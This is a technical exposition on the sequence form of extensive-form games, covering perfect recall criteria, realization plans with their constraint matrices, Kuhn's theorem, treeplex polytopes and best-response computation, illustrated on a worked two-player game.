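This forest is close to the one-player decision problem that Farina (2023) calls a tree-form decision process. The decision nodes of this process are the player's information sets, and at its observation nodes the player receives a signal. The path from the root to each decision node must contain the same information sets and actions, in the same order, as the player's paths to that information set in the game tree. In the worked game, an observation node at the root would join the two trees, with one signal leading to 1a, another leading to 1c, and a third ending the process at once. The definition doesn't fix the arrangement of the observation nodes, and Farina draws two valid processes for the first player in Kuhn poker, both with the information sets in the same order.

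In the example game of Farina and colleagues, player 1 has four information sets A, B, C and D with A ≺ B, A ≺ C and A ≺ D, and no other relations. They form a single tree rooted at A, whereas the information sets in the worked game form two trees. Action 1 at A leads to B and C, and action 2 leads to D. Without ∅, the eight sequences form two trees, one with sequence 1 above 3, 4, 5 and 6, and another with sequence 2 above 7 and 8. B and C are incomparable although both follow the same action, because player 1's opponent decides which one player 1 reaches. Farina and colleagues warn that "subtree" in their paper means a part of this order and not a part of the game tree. In the worked game, the subtree at 1a consists of 1a and 1b, although player 2's information set 2a lies between them in the game tree.

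A player's forest depends only on that player's own moves and information. In von Stengel's lecture slides, a variant of the worked game gives the opening move to player 2 instead of chance. Player 1's seven sequences and their order do not change. Player 2 now moves at the root, above both 2a and 2b, so player 2's two trees of information sets become one and the number of player 2's sequences rises from five to nine.

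### Counting strategies along the forest

The forest also explains why the sequence form grows much more slowly than the normal form. Liu defines a reduced pure strategy by following the forest from the top. The strategy chooses an action at every root information set. At any other information set J, it chooses an action if and only if it has chosen one at J's immediate predecessor that leads to J.

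The definition leads to a formula for the number of reduced pure strategies. Let N(σ) be the number of ways to plan ahead after playing the sequence σ. The player may face any of the information sets whose parent sequence is σ, and must plan for all of them. For each, the plan selects one action and then continues from there. Hence

N(σ) = ∏ Σ N((I, a)),

where the product runs over the information sets I with σ(I) = σ, and the sum runs over the actions a in A(I). If no information set has σ as its parent, then N(σ) = 1. For player 1 in the worked game,

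N(L) = 1, N(R) = 1 + 1 = 2, N(∅) = (1 + 2) · (1 + 1) = 6,

which matches the six rows of the reduced table. For player 1 in the example of Farina and colleagues, action 1 leaves 2 · 2 = 4 plans and action 2 leaves two, again six in all.

The formula has a product wherever several information sets share a parent sequence. If each sequence were the parent of at most one information set, the formula would contain only sums, and there could not be more reduced strategies than sequences.

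### A forest does not guarantee perfect recall

Perfect recall implies that both orders are forests. Four small games show how the converse fails. Each has one player besides chance, and that player cannot distinguish nodes labeled with the same letter.

```
Forgotten action
J
├─ a: K
│     ├─ c: leaf 1
│     └─ d: leaf 2
└─ b: K
      ├─ c: leaf 3
      └─ d: leaf 4

Uncertain earlier move
chance
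├─ J
│  ├─ a: K
│  │     ├─ c: leaf 1
│  │     └─ d: leaf 2
│  └─ b: leaf 3
└─ K
   ├─ c: leaf 4
   └─ d: leaf 5

Order fixed by chance
chance
├─ J
│  ├─ a: K
│  │     ├─ c: leaf 1
│  │     └─ d: leaf 2
│  └─ b: leaf 3
└─ K
   ├─ c: J
   │     ├─ a: leaf 4
   │     └─ b: leaf 5
   └─ d: leaf 6

Absent-minded driver
I
├─ stop: leaf 1
└─ continue: I
             ├─ stop: leaf 2
             └─ continue: leaf 3
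```

From here on, (J, a) precedes (K, c) if the player takes action a at J on the way to some node of K. This definition of the order on pairs does not require perfect recall.

In the forgotten-action example, the player chooses between a and b at J and no longer knows which was chosen when deciding at K. The information sets still form a chain, J ≺ K, and hence a forest. The pairs do not form a forest, because (J, a) and (J, b) both precede (K, c) and neither precedes the other, so (K, c) has two immediate predecessors.

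A player's uncertainty about an earlier move is harder to detect. The player arrives at K either after playing a at J or directly after the chance move, and cannot tell which. Again J ≺ K. Among the pairs, (J, a) precedes (K, c) and (K, d), and only ∅ precedes (J, b). Both orders are forests, and they have the same shape as the orders on 1a and 1b in the worked game, with a in place of R and b in place of L. The two games therefore cannot be distinguished by these orders alone. But the player's string at K is (J, a) on one path and ∅ on the other, so perfect recall fails. In the worked game the probabilities of RU and RV must add up to the probability of R, because R is the only way to reach 1b. The corresponding rule for c, d and a would be wrong here, because the player can also reach K without playing a.

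In this game, J comes before K on one path but not on the other, so the step from "some path" to "every path" fails. A player who remembered the move at J would know at K that chance had chosen the upper branch, and this would split K in two.

When chance decides the order, the player meets J before K on one branch and K before J on the other. Then J ≺ K and K ≺ J, so ≺ is not a partial order. The pairs (J, a) and (K, c) also precede each other. No path contains the same information set twice, and the conflict appears only when one compares paths. Having both J ≺ K and K ≺ J violates the ordering condition in Ritzberger's decomposition of perfect recall.

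In the absent-minded driver, an example by Piccione and Rubinstein, one path passes through the same information set I twice. The driver comes to two exits and cannot tell them apart or remember having passed one. Here I ≺ I, so the relation is not irreflexive, and the pair (I, continue) precedes itself.

The orders behave differently in the four games, but in each one the number of different strings shows whether the player has perfect recall. The number equals 1 + Σ |A(I)| if the player has perfect recall and is larger otherwise, because without perfect recall some pair ends more than one string.

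| Game | Order on information sets | Order on pairs | Different strings | 1 + Σ \|A(I)\| |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten action | forest | two immediate predecessors | 7 | 5 |
| Uncertain earlier move | forest | forest | 7 | 5 |
| Order fixed by chance | cycle | cycle | 9 | 5 |
| Absent-minded driver | I precedes itself | "continue" precedes itself | 5 | 3 |

### Perfect recall as nested choices

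The exact criterion is Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger's condition that any two of a player's choices are disjoint or nested. Their framework, which goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern, takes sets of outcomes as its basic objects. A node is the set of outcomes that are still possible once play has reached it, so these sets shrink as play proceeds, until a leaf contains only one outcome. In any game tree, two nodes either have no outcome in common or one contains the other. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger call this property "Trivial Intersection".

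A player's choices are also sets of outcomes. Let W(I, a) be the set of leaves that play can reach after the player takes a at any node of I. Unlike a node, such a set can contain leaves from distant parts of the tree. For instance, W(1c, C) in the worked game contains one leaf from branch 2 and two from branch 3. The criterion therefore requires a player's choices to have the same property as the nodes of a tree.

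In the uncertain earlier move, the four choices are

W(J, a) = {1, 2}, W(J, b) = {3}, W(K, c) = {1, 4}, W(K, d) = {2, 5}.

The sets for a and c share leaf 1, but leaf 2 belongs only to a and leaf 4 only to c. Because the sets overlap without being nested, the criterion correctly detects a lack of perfect recall, although both orders looked sound. The example with the forgotten action also fails the criterion, because a = {1, 2} and c = {1, 3} overlap in the same way. If chance fixes the order, the sets are a = {1, 2, 4} and c = {1, 4, 5}, which also overlap without being nested.

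For finite games, the theorem can be proved using only the strings. Assume first that the player has perfect recall and that W(I, a) and W(J, b), for two different pairs, share a leaf z. The path to z contains both moves. I and J are different information sets, since no path visits the same one twice. Suppose the path reaches I first. Then every path to J passes through I and takes a there. All leaves in W(J, b) therefore belong to W(I, a), so the two sets are nested.

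For the other direction, assume that any two choices are disjoint or nested and that every information set offers at least two actions. The argument has three parts.

No path can visit an information set I twice. If one did, the player could take a at the first visit and a different action a′ at the second, and the resulting leaf would lie in both W(I, a) and W(I, a′). But taking a at every visit leads to a leaf in W(I, a) but not in W(I, a′), and taking a′ at every visit leads to a leaf in W(I, a′) but not in W(I, a). The two sets would therefore overlap without being nested.

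Next, let h be a node of J whose path contains the move a at I. For any action b at J, the leaves that follow h and b belong to both W(J, b) and W(I, a), so one of these sets contains the other. W(J, b) cannot contain W(I, a), because J offers another action b′, and the leaves that follow h and b′ belong to W(I, a) but not to W(J, b). Hence W(J, b) lies inside W(I, a) for every b, so every leaf below any node of J belongs to W(I, a).

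It remains to show that the move a at I comes before, not after, every other node h′ of J. If it did not come before h′, every path from h′ to a leaf would have to pass through I, and the player would have to take a there each time. But a second action is available at I, and taking it leads to a leaf outside W(I, a). So the move comes before h′. The strings at any two nodes of J therefore contain the same pairs. If this holds at every information set, the pairs also occur in the same order, as with Perea's definition of perfect recall.

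Removing forced moves from the tree, as for the string test, ensures that each information set has at least two actions. Ritzberger showed in 1999 that one can define perfect recall in terms of choices, without mentioning information sets.

The forest structure also follows from the nested form. If any two choices are either disjoint or nested, the choices that contain a given non-empty set X form a chain, because they all share the elements of X and so no two are disjoint. This is the definition of a forest, with containment in place of the prefix order. Containment runs in the opposite direction, since a longer sequence leaves fewer outcomes open. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger note that a player's choices look like a tree that may have no root. Adding the set of all outcomes gives it a root, just as adding ∅ does for sequences.

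The test for perfect recall is whether any two choices are either nested or disjoint. It is not enough that the choices form a forest when ordered by containment. With the uncertain earlier move, no choice contains another, so the order has no relations and is trivially a forest, even though the player lacks perfect recall.

The criterion also fails if it is applied to information sets instead of choices. Under perfect recall, the sets of outcomes that pass through each information set are pairwise disjoint or nested, even when the sets for choices are included. But in the forgotten-action example, all four outcomes pass through both J and K, so their sets are equal and therefore nested, although the player has forgotten an action.

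Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger's framework cannot represent the absent-minded driver, so this test never applies to it. The choice to stop must include the outcomes of stopping at either exit, {1, 2}. The choice to continue must include everything that is still possible after the first exit, {2, 3}. The framework requires choices available at the same information set to be disjoint, but these two share outcome 2. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger defend the requirement by asking why a player should regard an outcome as possible if the player can prevent it. They also point to a two-player game with a repeated information set that satisfies this requirement but violates another of their axioms, the one that ties each combination of choices to a successor node.

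The exclusion comes from the framework, and Kuhn-style trees of nodes can describe the driver. In such a tree, W(I, stop) = {1, 2} and W(I, continue) = {2, 3} overlap without being nested, and the first part of the proof shows that the same happens in every finite game with a repeated information set and no forced moves. Anyone who has the game as a tree can therefore apply the criterion without first checking for absent-mindedness. The string test is still better for a computer, because the nested form requires comparing pairs of sets that may each contain a large share of the leaves.

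## Writing strategies as linear constraints read off the forest

The randomized strategies of a player with perfect recall correspond to the solutions of a short system of linear constraints read off the forest. Each information set gives one equation, in which the probability of the parent sequence equals the sum of the probabilities of the sequences that extend it by an action available there. The remaining constraints are x(∅) = 1 and non-negativity.

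### The realization plan and its equations

Let β be a behavior strategy. Its realization plan is a vector x with one entry for each sequence, and x(σ) is the product of the probabilities that β gives to the moves in σ. The empty sequence contains no moves, so x(∅) = 1. For player 1 in the worked game,

x(L) = β(L), x(R) = β(R), x(RU) = β(R)β(U), x(RV) = β(R)β(V), x(C) = β(C), x(D) = β(D).

The entry x(σ) is the probability that the player makes all the moves in σ if chance and the opponent make those moves possible. If player 1 always plays C at 1c, then x(C) = 1, even though play reaches 1c with probability only 0.4. The probabilities of chance and of the other players appear in the payoffs, not in the constraints, as in *Breaking the Square-Root Barrier for Linear Swap Regret in Polyhedral Games* (2026).

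Write σ(I)a for the parent sequence σ(I) followed by the pair (I, a). By definition, x(σ(I)a) = x(σ(I)) · β(a). The probabilities β(a) at I add up to 1, so summing over the actions gives

Σ x(σ(I)a) = x(σ(I)), where the sum runs over a in A(I).

Perfect recall enters here, because without it the right-hand side could differ from one node of I to another.

*Game-Theoretic Decision Making in Imperfect-Information Games* (Farina, 2023) calls these equations probability-flow conservation. Probability splits like a flow among the actions at an information set, but not among parallel information sets, each of which receives the parent's full probability. In the worked game, chance decides whether 1a or 1c occurs, so Player 1 has to plan for both. This gives x(L) + x(R) = 1 and x(C) + x(D) = 1, so the four entries directly below ∅ add up to 2. Treating x as a probability distribution over sequences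 and requiring x(L) + x(R) + x(C) + x(D) = 1 would exclude every pure strategy, because each pure strategy gives the value 1 to two of these entries.

### The constraint matrices

To write the equations as Ex = e, move x(σ(I)) to the left-hand side. A program can build the matrix from the forest in one pass:

```
add a row with +1 in column ∅ and right-hand side 1
for each information set I:
    add a row with right-hand side 0
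    put −1 in column σ(I)
    for each action a in A(I):
        put +1 in column (I, a)
```

For player 1 in the worked game, this produces four rows and seven columns. The last column of the table is the vector e.

| Row | ∅ | L | R | RU | RV | C | D | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1a | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1b | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
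| 1c | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Player 2's plan y satisfies Fy = f, with three rows and five columns:

| Row | ∅ | p | q | s | t | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2a | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2b | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The matrix E encodes the whole forest. The −1 in row 1b is in column R because 1b follows R. The two −1 entries in column ∅ mark 1a and 1c as root information sets. E has only 10 non-zero entries, one for each sequence and one for each information set, so its storage grows in proportion to the size of the forest.

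Conventions for this system vary. Farina's lecture notes omit ∅, which removes the first row and the first column. The equations for 1a and 1c then have the constant 1 on the right, so e becomes (1, 0, 1). Soleymani, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Gaussian Anticoncentration*, instead add a variable for each information set, equal to the entry of its parent sequence. They then keep only the entries of terminal sequences, those after which the player never moves again. For player 1 these are L, RU, RV, C and D. The dropped entry x(R) can be recovered as x(RU) + x(RV).

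### Every solution is a strategy

The derivation shows that every realization plan satisfies the equations. The converse also holds, which makes the description exact:

*For a player with perfect recall, a vector x is the realization plan of some behavior strategy if and only if x ≥ 0 and Ex = e.*

To prove the converse, take any x ≥ 0 with Ex = e and construct β one information set at a time. If x(σ(I)) > 0, let

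β(a) = x(σ(I)a) / x(σ(I)) for each a in A(I).

These numbers are non-negative, and they sum to 1 by the equation for I. If x(σ(I)) = 0, any probability distribution on A(I) works, for example the uniform one.

We now check that the realization plan of β is x by working down the forest from ∅. Both vectors have the entry 1 at ∅. Suppose they agree at σ(I). The plan of β then has the entry x(σ(I)) · β(a) at σ(I)a. If x(σ(I)) is positive, this product equals x(σ(I)a) by the choice of β. If x(σ(I)) is 0, the product is 0, and so is each x(σ(I)a), because these entries are non-negative and sum to x(σ(I)) = 0. Every sequence other than ∅ has exactly one parent, so the argument reaches each sequence once.

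Non-negativity is necessary. The vector with x(L) = 2, x(R) = −1, x(RU) = −1, x(RV) = 0, x(C) = 1 and x(D) = 0 satisfies all four equations for player 1, but no strategy plays L with probability 2.

### A conversion with numbers

Let player 1 play L with probability 0.25, U with 0.4 and C with 0.2. The plan follows by multiplication, starting at the top of the forest:

| Information set | Action | β(a) | x(σ(I)) | x(σ(I)a) |
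|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | L | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1a | R | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1b | U | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 1b | V | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 1c | C | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1c | D | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 |

With the columns in the order ∅, L, R, RU, RV, C, D, the plan is x = (1, 0.25, 0.75, 0.30, 0.45, 0.20, 0.80). Dividing the weight of each non-empty sequence by the weight of its parent recovers the behavior strategy β. For example, β(U) = x(RU) / x(R) = 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.4. Converting in either direction takes one multiplication or division per action.

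In the example where player 1 tosses a fair coin between LV and RU, averaging also works for plans, although it failed there for behavior strategies. With entries ordered L, R, RU, RV, the two plans are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). Their average is (½, ½, ½, 0), so x(RU) = ½, as under the coin toss. Dividing x(RU) by x(R) gives β(U) = ½ / ½ = 1.

In general, averaging two plans x and x′ with equal weights gives the action probability

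(x(σ(I))β(a) + x′(σ(I))β′(a)) / (x(σ(I)) + x′(σ(I))).

Each strategy's weight at I is proportional to the probability that the player's own moves under that strategy lead to I. In the example, the plan with L never leads to 1b, so its choice of V has weight 0. Counterfactual regret minimization, a learning algorithm for large games, uses the same weighting when it averages a player's strategies over time, according to *Regret Circuits* (2018).

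### When the denominator is zero

If player 1 always plays L, then x(R) = x(RU) = x(RV) = 0, and β(U) = x(RU) / x(R) would be 0 / 0. The plan doesn't determine β at 1b, but player 1 never reaches 1b, so any distribution on U and V yields the same plan.

The gap matters for stricter solution concepts than Nash equilibrium, some of which demand sensible behavior even after a player has made a mistake. One remedy is to require every action to have at least a small probability ε. The condition β(a) ≥ ε is not linear in x if one writes it as a fraction, but multiplying by x(σ(I)) turns it into

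x(σ(I)a) ≥ ε · x(σ(I)),

which is linear. All entries of x are then positive, and the division is always possible.

The same multiplication works for any linear condition on the probabilities at a single information set. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) applies it to a stricter requirement, under which the admissible distributions over m actions form a polytope with m! corners. The method adds m² non-negative variables per information set, arranged in a square array in which every row and every column must add up to x(σ(I)). With five actions, it uses 25 added variables instead of a list of 120 corners.

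Conditions that link different information sets do not become linear in this way. If player 1 had to play U at 1b with the same probability as C at 1c, the condition would be x(RU) = x(R) · x(C), which again multiplies two of player 1's variables.

### Mixed strategies and Kuhn's theorem

A mixed strategy μ also has a realization plan, whose entry x(σ) is the total probability that μ assigns to the pure strategies that prescribe every move in σ. Each pure strategy is a behavior strategy with probabilities 0 and 1, so its plan satisfies the equations. The plan of μ is a weighted average of these plans, so it also satisfies the equations, because they are linear. By the characterization above, some behavior strategy has the same plan as μ.

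If σ₁(z) and σ₂(z) are the players' sequences at a leaf z, the probability of reaching z is the product of x(σ₁(z)), y(σ₂(z)) and the chance probabilities on the path to z. A player's strategy affects this probability only through the plan, so two strategies with the same plan give the same outcome probabilities. Hence every mixed strategy of a player with perfect recall has an equivalent behavior strategy, which is Kuhn's theorem.

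Suppose player 1 draws one of four reduced pure strategies: L∗C with probability 0.2, L∗D with 0.05, RUD with 0.3 and RVD with 0.45. Adding up the strategies that contain each sequence gives x(L) = 0.25, x(R) = 0.75, x(RU) = 0.3, x(RV) = 0.45, x(C) = 0.2 and x(D) = 0.8. This is the plan from the conversion table. The behavior strategy in that table, however, makes independent choices at 1a and 1c and spreads its probability over all six reduced strategies:

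| | L∗C | L∗D | RUC | RUD | RVC | RVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing one of four plans | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Independent choices | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.36 |

In the first row player 1 never combines R with C, and in the second row player 1 does so with probability 0.15. Both rows give an expected payoff of 13.4 against ps and 11 against qt. The correlation between the choices at 1a and 1c does not affect the expected payoff, and the same is true of the correlation between player 2's choices at 2a and 2b.

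Conversely, a player can imitate any behavior strategy by drawing an action for every information set before the game starts, independently and with the probabilities β(a). The chance of drawing all the moves in σ is the product of their probabilities, so the realization plan is the same. Mixed and behavior strategies therefore produce the same set of realization plans.

Textbooks state Kuhn's theorem for players who know the whole game. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (Foo and Schipper, 2025) extends it to players who may be unaware of some events or actions. Every mixed strategy still has an equivalent behavior strategy if the player has perfect recall and, when unaware, does not falsely believe in events that never took place. The converse, that such equivalence implies perfect recall, fails unless the player's awareness stays constant along each path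 of play.

### The shape of the strategy set

The solutions of Ex = e, x ≥ 0 form a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides and finitely many corners. Algorithms researchers commonly call it a treeplex, a name that *Equilibrium Computation in Extensive-Form Games with Stochastic Action Sets* (2026) credits to Hoda and colleagues (2010).

The dimension of the polytope is the number of columns of E minus the number of rows, provided that no row is a combination of the others. To see that none is, suppose some combination of the rows equals zero, and take a lowest information set I in the forest whose row has a non-zero coefficient. In the column of an action at I, the only other non-zero entries belong to information sets below I, whose coefficients are zero. The combination therefore has a non-zero entry in that column, which is a contradiction. The same argument covers the first row if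 no information set has a non-zero coefficient. Because some plans have only positive entries, the inequalities do not lower the dimension, which is

Σ (|A(I)| − 1),

the number of free probabilities in a behavior strategy. It is 7 − 4 = 3 for player 1 and 5 − 3 = 2 for player 2.

Player 1's polytope is a triangular prism. The entries for L, RU and RV are non-negative and add up to 1, so they range over a triangle. The entries for C and D range over a line segment, independently of the first three. Player 2's polytope is a square with corners ps, pt, qs and qt. Player 2's mixed strategies form a tetrahedron with the same four corners, and converting them to plans flattens the tetrahedron onto the square. A fair coin toss between ps and qt and one between pt and qs both give the centre of the square.

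The corners of the polytope are exactly the plans whose entries are all 0 or 1, and these are the reduced pure strategies. In such a plan, exactly one action has the entry 1 at each information set whose parent sequence has the entry 1, and every action has the entry 0 at the other information sets. The plan therefore selects an action at exactly the information sets that the player's own earlier choices allow play to reach. For example, LUC and LVC merge into L∗C, which has the vector (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0).

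No entry of a plan exceeds 1, since entries never increase from parent to child. A plan made of zeros and ones therefore cannot be the average of two different plans, so it is a corner. There are no other corners, because every plan is a weighted average of the 0-1 plans of the pure strategies in an equivalent mixed strategy. Farina's thesis states Kuhn's theorem in this form, as the claim that the sequence-form polytope is the convex hull (the set of all weighted averages) of the deterministic plans.

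Linear equations with coefficients 0 and 1 can still produce fractional corners. For example, u + v = 1, v + w = 1 and u + w = 1 have the single solution (½, ½, ½). In *Kernelized Multiplicative Weights for 0/1-Polyhedral Games*, Farina, Lee and colleagues (2022) study the class of polytopes with only 0/1 corners, which includes sequence-form polytopes as well as unit cubes, permutations and flows on directed acyclic graphs. They run optimistic multiplicative weights on the corners of the sequence-form polytope, and each step takes time linear in the size of the game tree.

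### Building the polytope from the leaves up

The forest also gives a recursive construction of the polytope. It starts at the information sets with nothing below them and treats the parent's probability as 1 until the last moment. Farina describes it with two operations, and for player 1 it takes three steps:

1. At 1b, the probabilities of U and V form a line segment, with the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1).
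2. At 1a, player 1 either plays L, after which no further choice follows, or plays R and continues at 1b. In the order L, R, RU, RV, the first option contributes the point (1, 0, 0, 0). The second contributes the segment from (0, 1, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 0, 1). Their convex hull is a triangle.
3. The information set 1c is parallel to 1a and has a segment of its own. Joining the two blocks gives the Cartesian product, in which every point of the triangle occurs with every point of the segment. This is the prism.

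Step 2 needs the zeros because the strategy sets that follow different actions can have different dimensions, and averaging a continuation after L with one after R would make no sense. The construction therefore gives each continuation its own block of coordinates and puts zeros in the blocks of the actions not taken. When the player mixes the actions, each block is multiplied by the probability of its action, which produces the products in the plan.

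The numbers of corners add when we take a convex hull and multiply when we take a Cartesian product. This is the geometric counterpart of the formula for N(σ), and it again gives (1 + 2) × 2 = 6 for player 1.

The recursion also bounds the number of corners. If every information set has at most k actions and a pure strategy selects an action at no more than m information sets, there are at most k^m corners. At an information set, the count is at most k times that of the largest branch, which raises the exponent by one. For parallel information sets, the counts multiply, so the exponents add. For player 1, k = 2 and m = 3 (RUC uses all three information sets), so the bound is 8.

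The polytope can also be built from the top down. *Efficient Regret Minimization Algorithm for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (2019) starts with x(∅) = 1 and visits parent information sets before their children. At each one, it splits the parent sequence's entry into non-negative parts. For player 1, the number 1 splits into x(L) and x(R), then x(R) splits into x(RU) and x(RV), and then 1 splits again into x(C) and x(D). The top-down version uses a single operation and needs no special treatment of parallel information sets. The bottom-up version shows that parallel information sets are independent, which helps an algorithm that optimizes one block at a time. To maximize a linear function over the polytope, for example, such an algorithm takes the largest result among the actions at each information set and adds the best results of parallel blocks.

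### Drawing a pure strategy from a plan

Farina and colleagues give a procedure for drawing a complete pure strategy from a computed plan. It starts at the root information sets. At each information set I it visits, it draws an action a with probability x(σ(I)a) / x(σ(I)) and continues with every information set whose parent sequence is σ(I)a. It never divides by zero, because it only visits information sets after drawing actions with positive probability.

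With the plan from the conversion table, the procedure draws L at 1a with probability 0.25, in which case it skips 1b. If it draws R, it then draws U at 1b with probability 0.4. In either case, it draws C at 1c with probability 0.2. It therefore produces the strategy RUD with probability 0.75 · 0.4 · 0.8 = 0.24.

The procedure is unbiased: the average of the sampled 0/1 vectors is x. For RU, the probability of drawing both moves is (x(R) / x(∅)) · (x(RU) / x(R)) = x(RU). The intermediate terms cancel in the same way for any longer sequence.

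Sampling can produce any of the six reduced strategies here, but four are enough to represent the plan, and repeated subtraction finds them. Each step takes any pure strategy that uses only sequences with positive entries, gives it the largest weight that leaves no entry negative, and subtracts the weighted strategy from what remains of the plan. L∗C can come first with weight 0.2, which uses up x(C). L∗D then takes the remaining 0.05 of x(L), RUD takes 0.3, and RVD takes the final 0.45. This is the four-plan mixed strategy from the table above. Each step reduces at least one positive entry to zero, so there are never more steps than sequences, however many pure strategies the player has.

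### Checking a finished system

Most errors in a constraint system show up in a few counts:

- E has one row for each information set and one more, and 1 + Σ |A(I)| columns. For player 1 this makes 4 rows and 7 columns.
- Every column contains exactly one +1, since each sequence ends at one information set. The column ∅ has its +1 in the first row.
- Every row except the first contains exactly one −1. A second −1 means that the information set has two parents, so the player lacks perfect recall or the program has misread the tree. An entry of −2 usually means that the program subtracted the parent once per node. At 1b, which has two nodes, this would give −2x(R).
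- The right-hand side is 1 in the first row and 0 in all others.

These counts do not detect a −1 in the wrong column. If row 1b had its −1 under L instead of R, they would all still be correct. Inserting the plan of a known strategy can reveal the error, but some strategies miss it. When player 1 plays every action with probability ½, x(L) and x(R) are equal, so the faulty row still gives 0. The plan of RUC has x(L) = 0 and x(RU) = 1, so the faulty row gives 1 instead of 0. For larger games, a behavior strategy with unequal random probabilities at every information set is a convenient test, because its plan is unlikely to have equal entries that hide an error.

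## Building the payoff matrix and solving a zero-sum game

The payoffs of a two-player zero-sum game fit into a sparse matrix A, with one row for each sequence of player 1 and one column for each sequence of player 2. If the players use the realization plans x and y, the expected payoff to player 1 is xᵀAy. The matrix A and the constraint matrices E and F define a linear program, which maximizes or minimizes a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. Standard software can solve it, and the solution gives the value of the game and an optimal strategy for each player.

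### One entry for each leaf

For a leaf z, let w(z) be the payoff to player 1 and c(z) the product of the chance probabilities on the path to z. Play reaches z with probability c(z) · x(σ₁(z)) · y(σ₂(z)), so the leaf adds

c(z) · w(z) · x(σ₁(z)) · y(σ₂(z))

to the expected payoff. The number c(z) · w(z) does not depend on the strategies. It belongs in row σ₁(z) and column σ₂(z) of A. The tree walk that lists the sequences can fill the matrix if it also carries the chance probability c:

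```
start with a matrix A of zeros
at each leaf with payoff w, strings s1 and s2 and chance probability c:
    add c · w to the entry A[s1, s2]
```

For example, branch 1 of the worked game has chance probability 0.2, and the leaf after R, p and V has payoff 15. It adds 0.2 · 15 = 3 to row RV, column p. The twelve leaves produce this matrix, in which a blank stands for zero:

| | ∅ | p | q | s | t |
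|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 2 | | | | |
| L | 1 | | | | |
| R | | | | | |
| RU | | 2 | 4 | | |
| RV | | 3 | −1 | | |
| C | 2 | | | 4 | 10 |
| D | 4 | | | 6 | 3 |

Twelve of the 35 entries are non-zero. Row R contains only zeros because no leaf has the sequence R, but the row must stay because the constraints in E use the variable x(R).

The walk adds to an entry instead of overwriting it, because several leaves can have the same pair of sequences. Suppose the leaf with chance probability 0.4 and payoff 5 were split into two leaves, with probability 0.2 each and payoffs 0 and 10. Neither player would have moved before either leaf, so both leaves would add to the entry for (∅, ∅), and the total would still be 2. The matrix A therefore has at most as many non-zero entries as the game has leaves. In von Stengel's variant of the game, which has no chance moves, the twelve entries are the unweighted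 leaf payoffs.

The expected payoff xᵀAy is bilinear, which means that it is linear in x for fixed y and linear in y for fixed x. Take the plan from the conversion table, x = (1, 0.25, 0.75, 0.30, 0.45, 0.20, 0.80), against ps. Only the columns ∅, p and s count, and

xᵀAy = 2 + 0.25 + 2 · 0.30 + 3 · 0.45 + (2 + 4) · 0.20 + (4 + 6) · 0.80 = 13.4,

the same payoff as in the normal form.

Bilinearity also removes the local maximum that trapped a player searching over behavior strategies. If player 2 always plays q, branch 1 contributes x(L) + 4x(RU) − x(RV). This contribution rises steadily from 1 to 4 along the straight line from the plan for L to the plan for R and U. Dividing it by the chance probability 0.2 gives the payoff within the branch, which rises from 5 to 20, so a search that follows small improvements reaches the maximum.

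### Computing a best response

Suppose player 1 knows player 2's realization plan y. The vector g = Ay has one entry for each of player 1's sequences. The entry g(σ) is the sum of the payoffs at leaves where player 1's sequence is exactly σ, each weighted by the probability that chance and player 2 make the moves leading to that leaf. A best response maximizes xᵀg over player 1's realization plans x.

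No search through complete plans is necessary. Let u(I) be the most that player 1 can still collect from the information set I onward. An action a at I yields g(I, a) at once, plus the values of all information sets whose parent sequence is (I, a). Hence

u(I) = max over a in A(I) of [ g(I, a) + Σ u(J) ],

where the sum runs over the information sets J with σ(J) = (I, a). At the root, u₀ = g(∅) + Σ u(J), where the sum runs over the root information sets. The computation starts at the ends of the forest and moves upward:

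```
g = A y
for each information set I of player 1, children before parents:
    u(I) = largest g(I, a) over the actions a in A(I)
    record an action that attains it
    add u(I) to g at the parent sequence σ(I)
u0 = g(∅)
```

Let player 2 play each action with probability ½. Then g is 2 at ∅, 1 at L, 0 at R, 3 at RU, 1 at RV, 9 at C and 8.5 at D. The pass gives

- u(1b) = max(3, 1) = 3, with U,
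- u(1a) = max(1, 0 + 3) = 3, with R,
- u(1c) = max(9, 8.5) = 9, with C,
- u₀ = 2 + 3 + 9 = 14.

The best response is RUC. In the normal form, player 2's behavior is equivalent to playing each column with probability ¼, so the row RUC gives an expected payoff of (10 + 16 + 12 + 18) / 4 = 14.

Each u(I) is the expected payoff at information set I multiplied by the probability that chance and player 2 allow play to reach I. For 1c, u is 9 and this probability is 0.4, so a player who has reached 1c expects 9 / 0.4 = 22.5. Because the values are already weighted, the pass can add them directly across parallel information sets.

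### The same computation as a linear program

Finding a best response is a linear program: maximize xᵀ(Ay) subject to Ex = e and x ≥ 0. Every linear program has a dual, a second program with one variable for each constraint of the original. Here the dual has a variable for each row of E, which means one for each information set and one for the root:

minimize eᵀu subject to Eᵀu ≥ Ay.

The vector e has a single 1, in the first row, so eᵀu is u₀. The inequality for a sequence (I, a) comes from its column in E, which contains +1 at I and −1 at every information set that directly follows the sequence. It reads

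u(I) − Σ u(J) ≥ g(I, a).

This is the recursion of the upward pass with "at least" in place of the maximum.

Any u that satisfies these inequalities limits what player 1 can earn. For every plan x,

xᵀAy ≤ xᵀEᵀu = (Ex)ᵀu = eᵀu = u₀.

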